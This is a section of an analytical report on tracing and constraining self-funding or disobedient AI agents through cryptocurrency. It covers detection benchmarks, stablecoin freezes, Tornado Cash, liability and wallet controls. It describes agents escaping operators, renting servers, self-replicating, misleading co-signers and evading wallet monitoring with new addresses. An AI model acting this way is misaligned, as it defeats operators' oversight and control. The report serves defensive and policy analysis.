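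Weber and colleagues trained several models on the first 34 snapshots and tested them on the last 15. The best was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. When it called a transaction illicit, it was right 95.6% of the time (its precision), and it found 67% of the illicit transactions (its recall). Researchers often combine the two in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

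This gives a score of 0.788, where 1 is perfect. A graph neural network, which also learns from neighbouring transactions, scored 0.628, and an improved version scored 0.705.

A dark market closed in the 43rd snapshot. The date fits AlphaBay, which police shut down in July 2017. Every model did badly from then on. Even when Weber and colleagues retrained the random forest with the correct answers after each snapshot, it could not reliably find the new illicit transactions.

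In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) measured this collapse snapshot by snapshot. The average F1 of one graph network fell from 0.381 before the closure to 0.028 afterwards. Maganti attributes the fall mainly to a sudden drop in the share of illicit transactions, from 11.1% to 1.8%, which left the model's alert threshold in the wrong place.

Maganti's figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. By the last snapshot, the illicit share had recovered to 11.8%, almost the same as in training, yet the model found only 4% of the illicit transactions. Its ranking of the later transactions by suspicion was no better than chance, which moving the threshold cannot fix. The criminals who were left, or who came later, probably moved money differently from those in the training data. Criminal AI agents could well bring another change of this kind.

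### Scores that fell under stricter tests

The 2019 dataset also has a flaw that went unnoticed for years. Elliptic had hidden what most of the dataset's measurements meant, to protect its intellectual property. *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity* (Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues, 2026) worked out the meaning of more than 90% of them. Many describe the whole history of the addresses in a transaction, up to a date well after the test period. A model meant to judge a payment soon after it happened therefore had information from the future. Some addresses also appear in both the training and the test data, so a model could do well by remembering them.

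Liang and colleagues measured how much such problems matter in Elliptic++, an extension that labels about 265,000 addresses. A random forest scored an F1 of 0.846 when the training and test addresses came from the same periods. Its score fell to 0.291 when they removed information from the future and tested it only on addresses that first appeared after the training period. In that test, it found 23% of the illicit addresses, and 41% of its alerts were correct. A much simpler model did about as well.

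Maganti's random forest scored 0.821 on the original transactions, better than every graph network in the study, but it used the measurements that Šafář and colleagues criticise. Maganti also found that a graph network did better when the links between transactions were random (0.380) than when they were real (0.290). This probably reflects the dataset more than the value of following links to trace money. Investigators follow stolen coins for months, but each snapshot in the dataset covers less than three hours and leaves out the transactions before and after, as Šafář and colleagues point out.

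Elliptic's 2024 dataset, Elliptic2, avoids some of this by covering a full year. Bellei and colleagues, several of whom work for Elliptic, describe a network of 49 million clusters and 196 million transactions. It contains 121,810 short payment trails that end at a legitimate service such as an exchange. Elliptic marked 2,763 of them as suspicious because the money came from a criminal source. The task is to recognise the suspicious trails without knowing where the money came from.

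Models for this task are usually scored by average precision, which summarises what share of alerts are correct across all thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.023. Bellei and colleagues' best model scored 0.208, and later the same year another team reported 0.97 with a method called RevTrack.

*Who Sent It or How It Moved?* (Uddin, 2026) explains most of that leap. The same senders fund many of the trails, so a model can recognise a sender from the training data and ignore how the money moved. A simple lookup of how often each sender had funded suspicious trails before scored 0.954. A rebuilt version of RevTrack's classifier matched the original 0.97, but scored only 0.126 without information about the senders.

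Uddin then tested a different model on trails whose senders were mostly new to it, and its score fell from 0.975 to 0.746. A model of that kind scored 0.186 when it could use only the trail and the receivers. In a 2026 study that Uddin cites, the score of Buu and Kim's detector fell similarly, from 0.966 to 0.673, when the training and test data shared no participants.

A score of 0.746 is still far better than guessing, and Uddin fairly notes that recognising a type of sender is a real skill. But the test may have inflated the score. A few large, legitimate services funded many trails and so appeared in both the training and test data, which made any unfamiliar sender more likely to be a criminal. On the real blockchain, new wallets appear all the time, and most belong to ordinary people.

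Uddin's most encouraging result was for single transactions in Elliptic++, where the score fell only from 0.986 to 0.883 with new senders. But that test still mixed earlier and later transactions, the shortcut that mattered most in Liang and colleagues' study of addresses.

These datasets cover only Bitcoin, and the first is now about nine years old. The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 spread the stolen money over 16 blockchains. Tracing companies have newer data and far more labels, so their private tools may be much better than these models, but the public studies don't measure the difference.

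### Why most alerts are wrong

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if launderers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 wallets belong to launderers, and a detector catches 90% of those wallets and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 900 launderers' wallets and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 8% of its 10,890 alerts are correct.

If an analyst needed half an hour for each alert, checking them all would take about 5,400 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. Catching more launderers would hardly help, since only 9% of the detector's alerts would be correct even if it caught all 1,000. To be more useful, it would have to flag fewer innocent people.

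| Innocent wallets wrongly flagged | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,890 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1,899 | 47% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 90% |

The first row is close to ordinary practice. Weber and colleagues put the industry's usual false-positive rate at upwards of 90%.

Bellei and colleagues' model seems to do better, with 245 of its 1,010 alerts (24%) correct, partly because about 2.4% of the trails in that test were suspicious. The model caught 84% of those and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the others. At the same rates, if only one trail in 1,000 belonged to a launderer, just 1.3% of its alerts would be correct.

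The results were more favourable in a check with real customers, in which Bellei and colleagues gave an exchange 52 deposits that the model had flagged. The exchange found 14 of the accounts potentially involved in illicit activity and had firmly linked eight of those to money laundering or fraud. By its count, fewer than 0.1% of its customers had such links. This is the best evidence that these models can help in practice, but the sample is small and may have consisted of the cases the model was surest about. The exchange could also check the deposits against its customer files, which an outside investigator would have to request.

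AI may reduce the cost of false alarms. TRM Labs recommends using generative AI to sort alerts, and a language model could probably read a wallet's history for much less than it costs to pay an analyst to do it. But the evidence needed to settle a case is often in the private records of an exchange or server company, so AI would reduce the backlog of alerts but not eliminate it.

### What might give an agent away

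Elliptic used the time of day as a clue in the Binance case, where mixing at certain hours suggested that people in China might have taken over. Wallet activity at all hours might similarly point to an AI agent, which can run around the clock, but exchange payment systems and simple scripts also run day and night. An agent might also be inactive for most of the day to save money, as EternalSeedBox's nodes are.

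Speed is no better as a sign of an AI agent, because trading bots have reacted within seconds for years. An agent that used a language model to decide on each payment separately might well be slower than a script, because the model takes time to run.

How a wallet's operator responds to failure could be more revealing. The software that moved the Binance money often repeated failed transactions unchanged, which was one reason to think it was a script. A person would try something else, but would take longer and need to sleep. An operator who kept finding new ways around obstacles, within a minute and at any hour, would look more like an agent than a script or a person. TRM Labs expects agents to change their behaviour when market conditions change or when they notice signs of detection. An agent could still hide this by writing a script and leaving it to run.

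The most specific sign would be regular payments for AI models and servers, although many honest developers make these too. An agent that funds itself has to make them, whereas most thieves want money to spend on other things. An investigator needs to know which addresses belong to the sellers to spot these payments, and would miss them if the agent paid through a middleman or with a card.

A hypothetical example shows how much these signs might narrow a search. Suppose that 50,000 of the million wallets are automated and that 10 of the 1,000 launderers are unattended agents. A perfect detector of automation would flag all 50,000 wallets, but only 10 of them, or one in 5,000, would belong to unattended agents laundering money.

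Combining it with the laundering detector would help a lot. That detector would catch nine of the ten agents, and about 500 of its 9,990 false alarms would be automated wallets, so nearly 2% of the combined list would be agents. Investigators could narrow the list further by keeping only wallets that also paid regularly for models and servers. If only one in 100 of the 500 did, about five would remain alongside the nine agents. The real list would be longer, because human launderers also use scripts and some of them rent servers.

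Nobody has the data to replace these invented numbers. Marino and Juels propose watching for agentic "signatures" on transactions, and TRM Labs wants monitoring to include a baseline of normal behavior for autonomous systems, but neither proposal comes with a tested detector. Allen and colleagues write that AI analysis of blockchains works best in controlled settings with ample training data, and there is no confirmed criminal agent to provide that data. Lawful agents are an imperfect substitute, since Yu and colleagues could not confirm that the trading agents they studied worked without people.

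### Looking for dirty money or for an agent

Under existing monitoring, an exchange that receives a payment can check whether the coins have passed through addresses linked to a theft, a scam or a sanctioned group. It does not need to know whether a person or a program sent them. If an agent stole coins from a smart contract and the victim reported the theft, those coins would be as suspicious as any other stolen coins, and a company able to freeze them would have the same grounds to do so.

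Tracing stolen coins does not help investigators find an agent that has escaped its operator and pays its expenses with legitimate income. The agent that earned money from blog posts, for example, had no stolen coins to trace. Such an agent might be dangerous because of what it planned to do with its servers, but its payments would look like those of a small business.

When investigators suspect an agent, TRM Labs suggests asking who controlled the wallet, who configured the agent and who benefited, and looking for answers in server logs and cloud records as well as on the blockchain. These questions make sense for a criminal's agent, which eventually has to pay the criminal. But a disobedient agent may have no human beneficiary, because its money would go to server companies and model providers.

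Repeated payments for a server would be unusual for a thief, and investigators could use them to work out where to look. The server company knows which machine each payment was for and can switch it off. In this respect, an agent that hides its name but keeps paying for a server is easier to stop than a human who can leave the coins alone and disappear.

Copies may also expose one another. Each EternalSeedBox node sends its child some starting money, so the payments form a family tree on the public ledger. An investigator who identified one node could probably find many of the others. A fleet could make these links harder to see, but it would pay extra fees and more could go wrong.

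For now, operators are more likely to notice a disobedient agent on their own computers than on a blockchain. Alibaba's firewall detected ROME's mining, and a security alert led OpenAI to the agents on its research cluster. Marino and Juels suggest that wallet companies and exchanges should also monitor accounts they know belong to agents. This could catch an agent that misused the wallet its operator gave it, but an agent could evade the monitoring by secretly creating a new address.

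### What tracing misses, and what it can find later

Some cryptocurrencies, called privacy coins, are designed to hide payments. Allen and colleagues give the example of Zcash, which can prove that a secret payment was valid without revealing its details. Tracing software cannot directly follow coins through such payments. Investigators can sometimes see money enter and leave a privacy coin, and may guess at a link if the amounts and times match, but this is much weaker evidence than a public trail. Fewer sellers accept privacy coins, so an agent might have to swap them for a more widely accepted currency before it could pay its bills.

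Small sums are probably a bigger problem for investigators, because few police forces would spend weeks tracing $2,000, even though that could pay for a modest agent for a year. Automatic screening costs almost nothing per payment and can still identify the stolen coins, but only if somebody has reported the theft and a tracing company has labelled the address, which may never happen for many small thefts.

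Moving funds quickly helps a thief before anyone reacts. But even if the thief makes a thousand transfers in a minute, each one leaves a public record that software can follow long afterward.

Those records also become more useful as investigators learn more, because a label added in 2028 can explain a payment from 2026. Elliptic, for example, removed the identifiers of all 203,769 transactions in its dataset before publishing it. An outside researcher later matched about 99.5% of the transactions to the public ledger, and Šafář and colleagues identified the rest.

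Late discovery matters a great deal for a human criminal, whom the police can arrest years after the crime. It matters less for an agent, which by then may have spent its money and moved on or shut down. Even so, the blockchain record could still lead investigators to surviving copies of the agent, unspent coins or whoever set it up.

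## Freezing funds and assigning blame: stablecoins, Tornado Cash and rules for agents

Finding an agent's coins does little good unless somebody can stop the agent from spending them. Nobody can do that for bitcoin in a private wallet, but the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze them, and have frozen billions of dollars' worth. They often act too late to stop a thief who moves the funds within hours. Legal duties also leave a gap, because they apply to companies and identifiable people, not to an agent that holds its own keys.

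### How an issuer freezes tokens

The smart contract behind a stablecoin records how many tokens each address holds. Tether's contract for USDT also has a list of blocked addresses. To freeze an address, Tether adds it to the list with a transaction, and the contract then rejects every payment out of it. With a second transaction Tether can delete the frozen tokens, and it can issue new ones to the victim. According to *The Tether Freeze Regime*, an analysis by the blockchain-data company Bitquery, a single key controls both functions and the holder gets no warning.

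About 29% of frozen addresses received money after the freeze, for a total of $918 million that their owners could not send on. An agent that didn't notice the freeze might keep collecting income in a wallet it could no longer use.

Tether freezes USDT in response to police requests, often before any court case begins, as well as the US sanctions list and its own monitoring of the blockchain, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal. Circle is more reluctant. Its terms reserve a broad power to freeze USDC at "Blocked Addresses", as *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) notes, but its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, says it uses the power only when a court or law enforcement directs it to. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires issuers to be able to carry out such orders.

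Circle's policy drew criticism in April 2026, after a theft of up to $280 million from the trading platform Drift. Circle did not stop the thieves as they moved about $230 million in USDC between blockchains over several hours, according to PYMNTS's *Circle CEO Defends Company’s Response to Stablecoin Hacks* (2026). Circle's defenders said it could face legal risk if it froze money without an order. Tether gave Drift financial help, and one marketing executive swapped $45,000 of USDC for USDT to reward it, Fortune (2026) reported. The supply of the two coins on Drift's blockchain barely changed the next day, so customers do not yet seem to be putting much pressure on Circle.

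### How much they freeze, and how late

Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT, including over 1.5 billion after the Binance theft, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*. This is roughly consistent with Bitquery, which had independently counted $5.85 billion frozen across 11,045 addresses by 12 August 2026, before the theft.

Circle had frozen only about $110 million by January 2026, according to Protos' *‘Bad actor’ Circle slammed for letting stolen $3M USDC sit unfrozen*. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reported that Circle then froze more than $800 million after the Binance theft, so that case probably accounts for most of the money it has frozen.

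Bitquery also measured how much of the money sent to each address had left before Tether froze the address. The table groups the addresses by the time between the first payment received and the freeze.

| Time until the freeze | Share already gone, Ethereum | Share already gone, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8–30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31–180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

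Bitquery's figures show that when Tether acts within a week, most of the money is still there on Ethereum. On Tron, a cheaper blockchain where 87% of 2026's freezes took place, 72% has already gone by then, so the figures don't support Bitquery's broader conclusion that acting within a week catches most of the money. Only about a fifth of the freezes in 2026 came within a week on either blockchain.

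The figures make Tether look somewhat slower than it is. They measure time from when an address first receives money, which may be long before any crime, and they include ordinary spending in the money that left. A few very busy addresses also dominate the totals. For the median frozen address on Ethereum, no money had left before the freeze.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, counted addresses instead of dollars. On Ethereum, up to August 2025, at least 7.3% of the addresses that Tether blocked and 18.7% of those that Circle blocked were empty when the freeze took effect. If Circle waits for an order before freezing, that would explain its higher share, but the study does not establish the cause.

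### When an agent could move first

Tether says its quickest large response, after the Binance theft, took about 30 minutes. In *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* (2025), the tracing company AMLBot described a 44-minute gap between the start of a freeze and when it took effect, and counted $78 million moved during such delays. The Drift thieves had several hours. An agent with a few thousand dollars could finish its swaps within any of these windows, but so could a person with a script. The agent's advantage is that it could react immediately at any hour, even to a situation nobody had planned for.

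Small thefts may never prompt a freeze, but addresses with small balances are sometimes frozen. About 17% of the frozen addresses that still held money had less than $1,000, and Bitquery thinks mistakes are most common among these.

A mistaken freeze could shut an agent down. Tether has unfrozen 1,303 addresses, and labelling companies had linked only four of them to anything illegal, which suggests that most of the freezes were errors. The median wait was 386 days on Ethereum and 49 on Tron. Fewer than a quarter of these addresses were unfrozen within 30 days, the length of one of EternalSeedBox's server leases. A business could borrow money and hire a lawyer while it waited, but an agent with one wallet and no human behind it would probably lose its server, even if it had earned all its money honestly.

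Ether has no issuer to freeze it, but others sometimes can. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, has emergency powers and froze 8,426 ether after the Binance theft, according to IBTimes UK. Whether anyone can freeze a coin therefore depends on the blockchain it is on as well as the type of coin.

Courts can also act without knowing who the thief is. In November 2026, a court in Abu Dhabi granted Binance a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion against unknown persons, according to The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Such an order could presumably cover coins held by an agent, since the court would not first have to decide what kind of entity the defendant was. But the order works only through companies that obey it, and UA.News reported that it cannot block transfers from wallets the thieves control.

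A court order helps victims get their money back because some companies won't return frozen funds without one. Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack* reported that the US Justice Department had obtained authority over $1.2 billion of the $2.7 billion frozen after the theft.

### Who has to ask for a name

In 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, issued guidance that divides those who deal in virtual currency into users, exchangers and administrators. Allen and colleagues note that only exchangers and administrators count as money transmitters. A money transmitter has to register, identify customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions, generally those of $2,000 or more. A user who spends their own coins has none of these duties.

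In 2019 guidance, FinCEN applied the same distinction to newer businesses. Companies that keep their customers' keys and people who run mixing services are money transmitters, but people who only publish mixing software, or who keep their own keys and pay for their own purchases, are not. When a program moves other people's money on a blockchain, the program, its owners or operators, or both may count as the transmitter.

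An agent that earns coins and pays its own bills is acting as a user, so these rules would not require anyone to register it or report its payments. If it ran an exchange or a mixing service for others, the 2019 guidance would apply, but a regulator would need to find a person or company to enforce it against.

The server company is usually outside the rules too, because it accepts coins as payment for its own product and does not move money for customers. FinCEN's guidance therefore does not require it to identify them, so no one has to check who is paying when the coins come from a self-held wallet. The company must still obey sanctions, and it commits a crime if it knowingly handles stolen money.

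International rules have a similar limit. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, extended its "travel rule" to cryptocurrency in 2019. The rule requires an exchange that sends coins for a customer to pass the names of the sender and the recipient to the receiving exchange. Countries may apply lighter requirements below $1,000 or €1,000, and the US threshold is $3,000. Most of an agent's monthly server payments would be smaller than that.

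When a customer withdraws coins to a self-held wallet, there is no company at the other end to receive the information. EU exchanges must check that the customer controls the wallet if the transfer is above €1,000, but nobody has to check the next payment from that wallet to another one. FATF's 2026 work on stablecoins and self-held wallets concerns this gap. The stablecoin issuer is the only company that can still intervene, because it can freeze its tokens at any address, but it normally doesn't know who holds them.

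In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) expects agents to appear first in decentralised finance, the trading and lending services that run on smart contracts. Unlike banks, smart contracts do not check who controls an address. The duties therefore affect an agent when it needs an exchange, a payment card or a wallet company, but hardly at all while it trades through smart contracts and pays merchants directly.

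### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, a mixer made of smart contracts, is the nearest precedent for an agent that nobody can switch off. Users deposit a fixed sum and later withdraw it to a different address, and the contracts verify that the user made a deposit without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main contracts.

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Circle froze the USDC held in the sanctioned contracts. The contracts kept running, but the sanctions deterred many of the people and companies that had dealt with the mixer. Its use on Ethereum fell dramatically, according to earlier research that *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) describes.

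Some Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the service. In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. Sanctions law lets the Treasury block property, and the court held that a contract nobody can own or control is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Prosecutors pursued the developers instead. In May 2024, a Dutch court convicted Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court held the developers responsible for a tool that worked as they had designed it, with no effective barrier to criminals, and did not accept the excuse that the contracts ran on their own. Pertsev left detention under electronic monitoring in February 2025 to prepare his appeal.

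In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions, so prosecutors could try him again on those. The following month, Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

The dispute in Storm's case is about control. He argued that he could not have transmitted money he never held, which is close to the distinction FinCEN drew in 2019 between a mixing service and mixing software. The judge had ruled before the trial that the offence does not require control of the money. Prosecutors also pointed to the developers' actions after publishing the contracts, such as running a website that made the contracts easy to use and profiting from a related token. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice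 Department official said that merely writing code without ill intent was not a crime.

### Releasing an agent and walking away

Someone who releases a self-funding agent probably can't rely on the appeals court's ruling to argue that nobody owns the agent and so the law cannot touch it. The ruling was about contracts that run on a whole network of computers and that nobody can stop anyone else from using. An agent runs on particular servers, which belong to someone, and its coins are property even if no human has the key.

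The court also did not address whether the developers were guilty. The prosecutions suggest that what a person knows and keeps doing matters more than whether they can still stop the program. A developer who takes a share of the agent's income, sends it updates or advertises its services is in a much worse legal position than one who published code and had no further involvement. The shared wallet and the "tax" that Qu and colleagues expect in early self-funding agents would therefore give prosecutors evidence of motive and a trail of payments.

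Giving up control of an agent would not be much of a defence if the agent's purpose was criminal from the start. Someone who tells an agent to extort companies and then destroys their own access has still started the extortion. The Dutch court's reasoning would be a particular problem for them, because they chose a design that left them unable to stop the agent.

Blame is hardest to assign when an agent with a harmless goal turns to crime by itself. A criminal conviction usually requires intent or knowledge. Tornado Cash had human customers who knew their money was stolen, but in this case there may be no human who intended the crime. A civil claim for negligence seems more promising. Its success would depend on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the danger, and each incident like the break-in at Hugging Face makes it harder to deny that the danger was foreseeable.

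### Four candidates for the blame

Gong takes the most conventional position, that the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts stays legally responsible for it. This gives deployers a reason to limit and monitor their agents. The approach works well for a bank with a payment agent, but badly if the deployer is anonymous, has no money or has lost control of the agent. Qu and colleagues object that the law assumes an owner who remains identifiable and accountable.

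Another option is to hold the developer liable. Qu and colleagues mention a Florida case in which a federal judge let a product liability claim proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. A large AI company can pay damages and fix the product for every user at once. The objection is that a general-purpose model has millions of uses, and someone else may have retrained it, attached the wallet and chosen the goal. New EU liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software but exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so they would often not apply to a hobbyist who publishes the agent's code.

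Making whoever profits from an agent give up those profits avoids some of these problems, because it applies even to people who wrote none of the agent's code. But the server company also profits, and so might thousands of people who bought a token like those on Spore.fun and had no say in what the agent did. A disobedient agent that spends all its income on servers may have no human beneficiary except its suppliers. Holding a supplier liable would be harsh unless it had ignored a clear warning.

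Qu and colleagues also consider giving the agent itself a limited legal status, somewhat like a company's. A court could then fine it, order it to stop and require it to carry insurance or post a bond. This status would not imply that the agent had human rights. They warn that people could use such an agent to escape blame while keeping the gains.

The agent may also have almost nothing to seize. One that costs $150 a month to run and keeps a three-month reserve has $450, far too little to compensate the victim of a $75,000 extortion. A bond would help, but only a law-abiding deployer would post one.

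Qu and colleagues therefore prefer to make the agent's funds open to seizure while keeping liability for people who materially enable the agent or benefit from it, especially if they left out required safeguards. This is the most sensible of the proposals because it does not let anyone avoid liability by blaming the agent. Making the funds open to seizure adds less than it seems to, since issuers and courts can already freeze coins without giving their holder any legal status. No legal status would help them reach bitcoin whose key only the agent has.

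### Controls in the agent's wallet

A control can constrain a criminal's agent only if someone other than the criminal runs it. Most proposed controls for agent wallets don't meet this condition, because the operator sets the limits. They are still useful to honest operators, and they guard against some of the ways an agent might disobey its operator.

Gong recommends spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients, and a way to withdraw the agent's authority quickly. The wallet should enforce these limits, so that they hold even when the model misbehaves. A cap alone would do little to stop an agent from renting its own server. A cap of $25 a day, which many businesses would consider strict, would still allow $750 a month, enough to run a cheap hosted model around the clock. A list of approved recipients would be a much better defence, because it could exclude server companies.

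With human co-signature, the wallet pays only if a person also signs. Requiring this for every payment would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so Gong proposes it for unusual amounts, new recipients and changes to the agent's permissions. It is a strong control when the person understands what they are signing, but Bybit's signers did not. An agent trying to mislead its operator could exploit the same lack of understanding.

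These limits protect the operator's funds from a disobedient agent, but none of them stops the agent from earning or stealing money and keeping it at a new address of its own.

Gong's "Know Your Agent" is an identity check for software. A company would record who operates an agent, what it is able and permitted to do, what led to each action and who can stop it. These records would help an exchange decide which agents to serve and whom to contact when one went wrong. A criminal would either not register the agent or present it as a person, so the scheme constrains criminals only where sellers refuse everyone who fails the check.

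### Controls that others hold

A circuit breaker, which pauses a contract or limits withdrawals when something looks wrong, constrains criminals if the potential victim has one. It works the same way whether the attacker is a person, a script or an agent. During the Balancer hack of November 2025, the board that governs the Gnosis bridge temporarily stopped several major tokens from leaving, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*.

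Whoever holds that power could misuse it or act too late. The trading platform Curve limits the risk of misuse by giving its emergency committee narrow powers. The committee can stop new reward tokens from being issued, for example, but cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals. That protects users from the committee, but it would prevent the committee from stopping a thief's withdrawal. An automatic breaker is faster but more likely to stop innocent customers by mistake.

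Identity checks by server companies partly restrict both kinds of agent. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Criminals can use stolen documents or go to sellers abroad, and RepliBench's tasks are simplified, so it is unclear how well agents would handle a real check. Even so, an agent that had to find a careless seller each time would have fewer places to run and would pay more. The checks would hinder a disobedient agent most, because it has no human accomplice whose documents it could use.

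Server companies can also act after a theft, and the law already allows authorities to seize criminals' servers. In November 2026, the Justice Department seized cloud infrastructure behind a separate North Korean operation that had stolen more than $400 million in 18 months, Mint reported. Investigators did not need the hackers' keys or cooperation. The same approach would work against an agent on rented servers if the authorities found all the servers before the agent made new copies of itself.

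Companies that sell access to models could also check customers' identities. If someone opened an account with a stolen identity, the company could still close it if its requests looked criminal. Identity checks would not affect the use of downloaded models, and they would burden many honest developers, who now buy cheap access with little more than an email address and a card.

The earliest measure is the pre-release testing that Marino and Juels recommend. The results could justify stronger safeguards or a delayed release, which would affect criminals indirectly by limiting which models they can get. Testing matters most for downloadable models, because the developer cannot recall them once they are released. It could also help with disobedient agents if it measured whether a model seeks money without being told to, as well as whether it can steal when asked.

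Qu and colleagues argue, correctly, that regulation will reduce the number of compliant deployments without eliminating anonymous or malicious ones. But this is a weak argument against rules for sellers, because a server company with an address, a bank account and staff usually cannot ignore the law the way an anonymous developer can.
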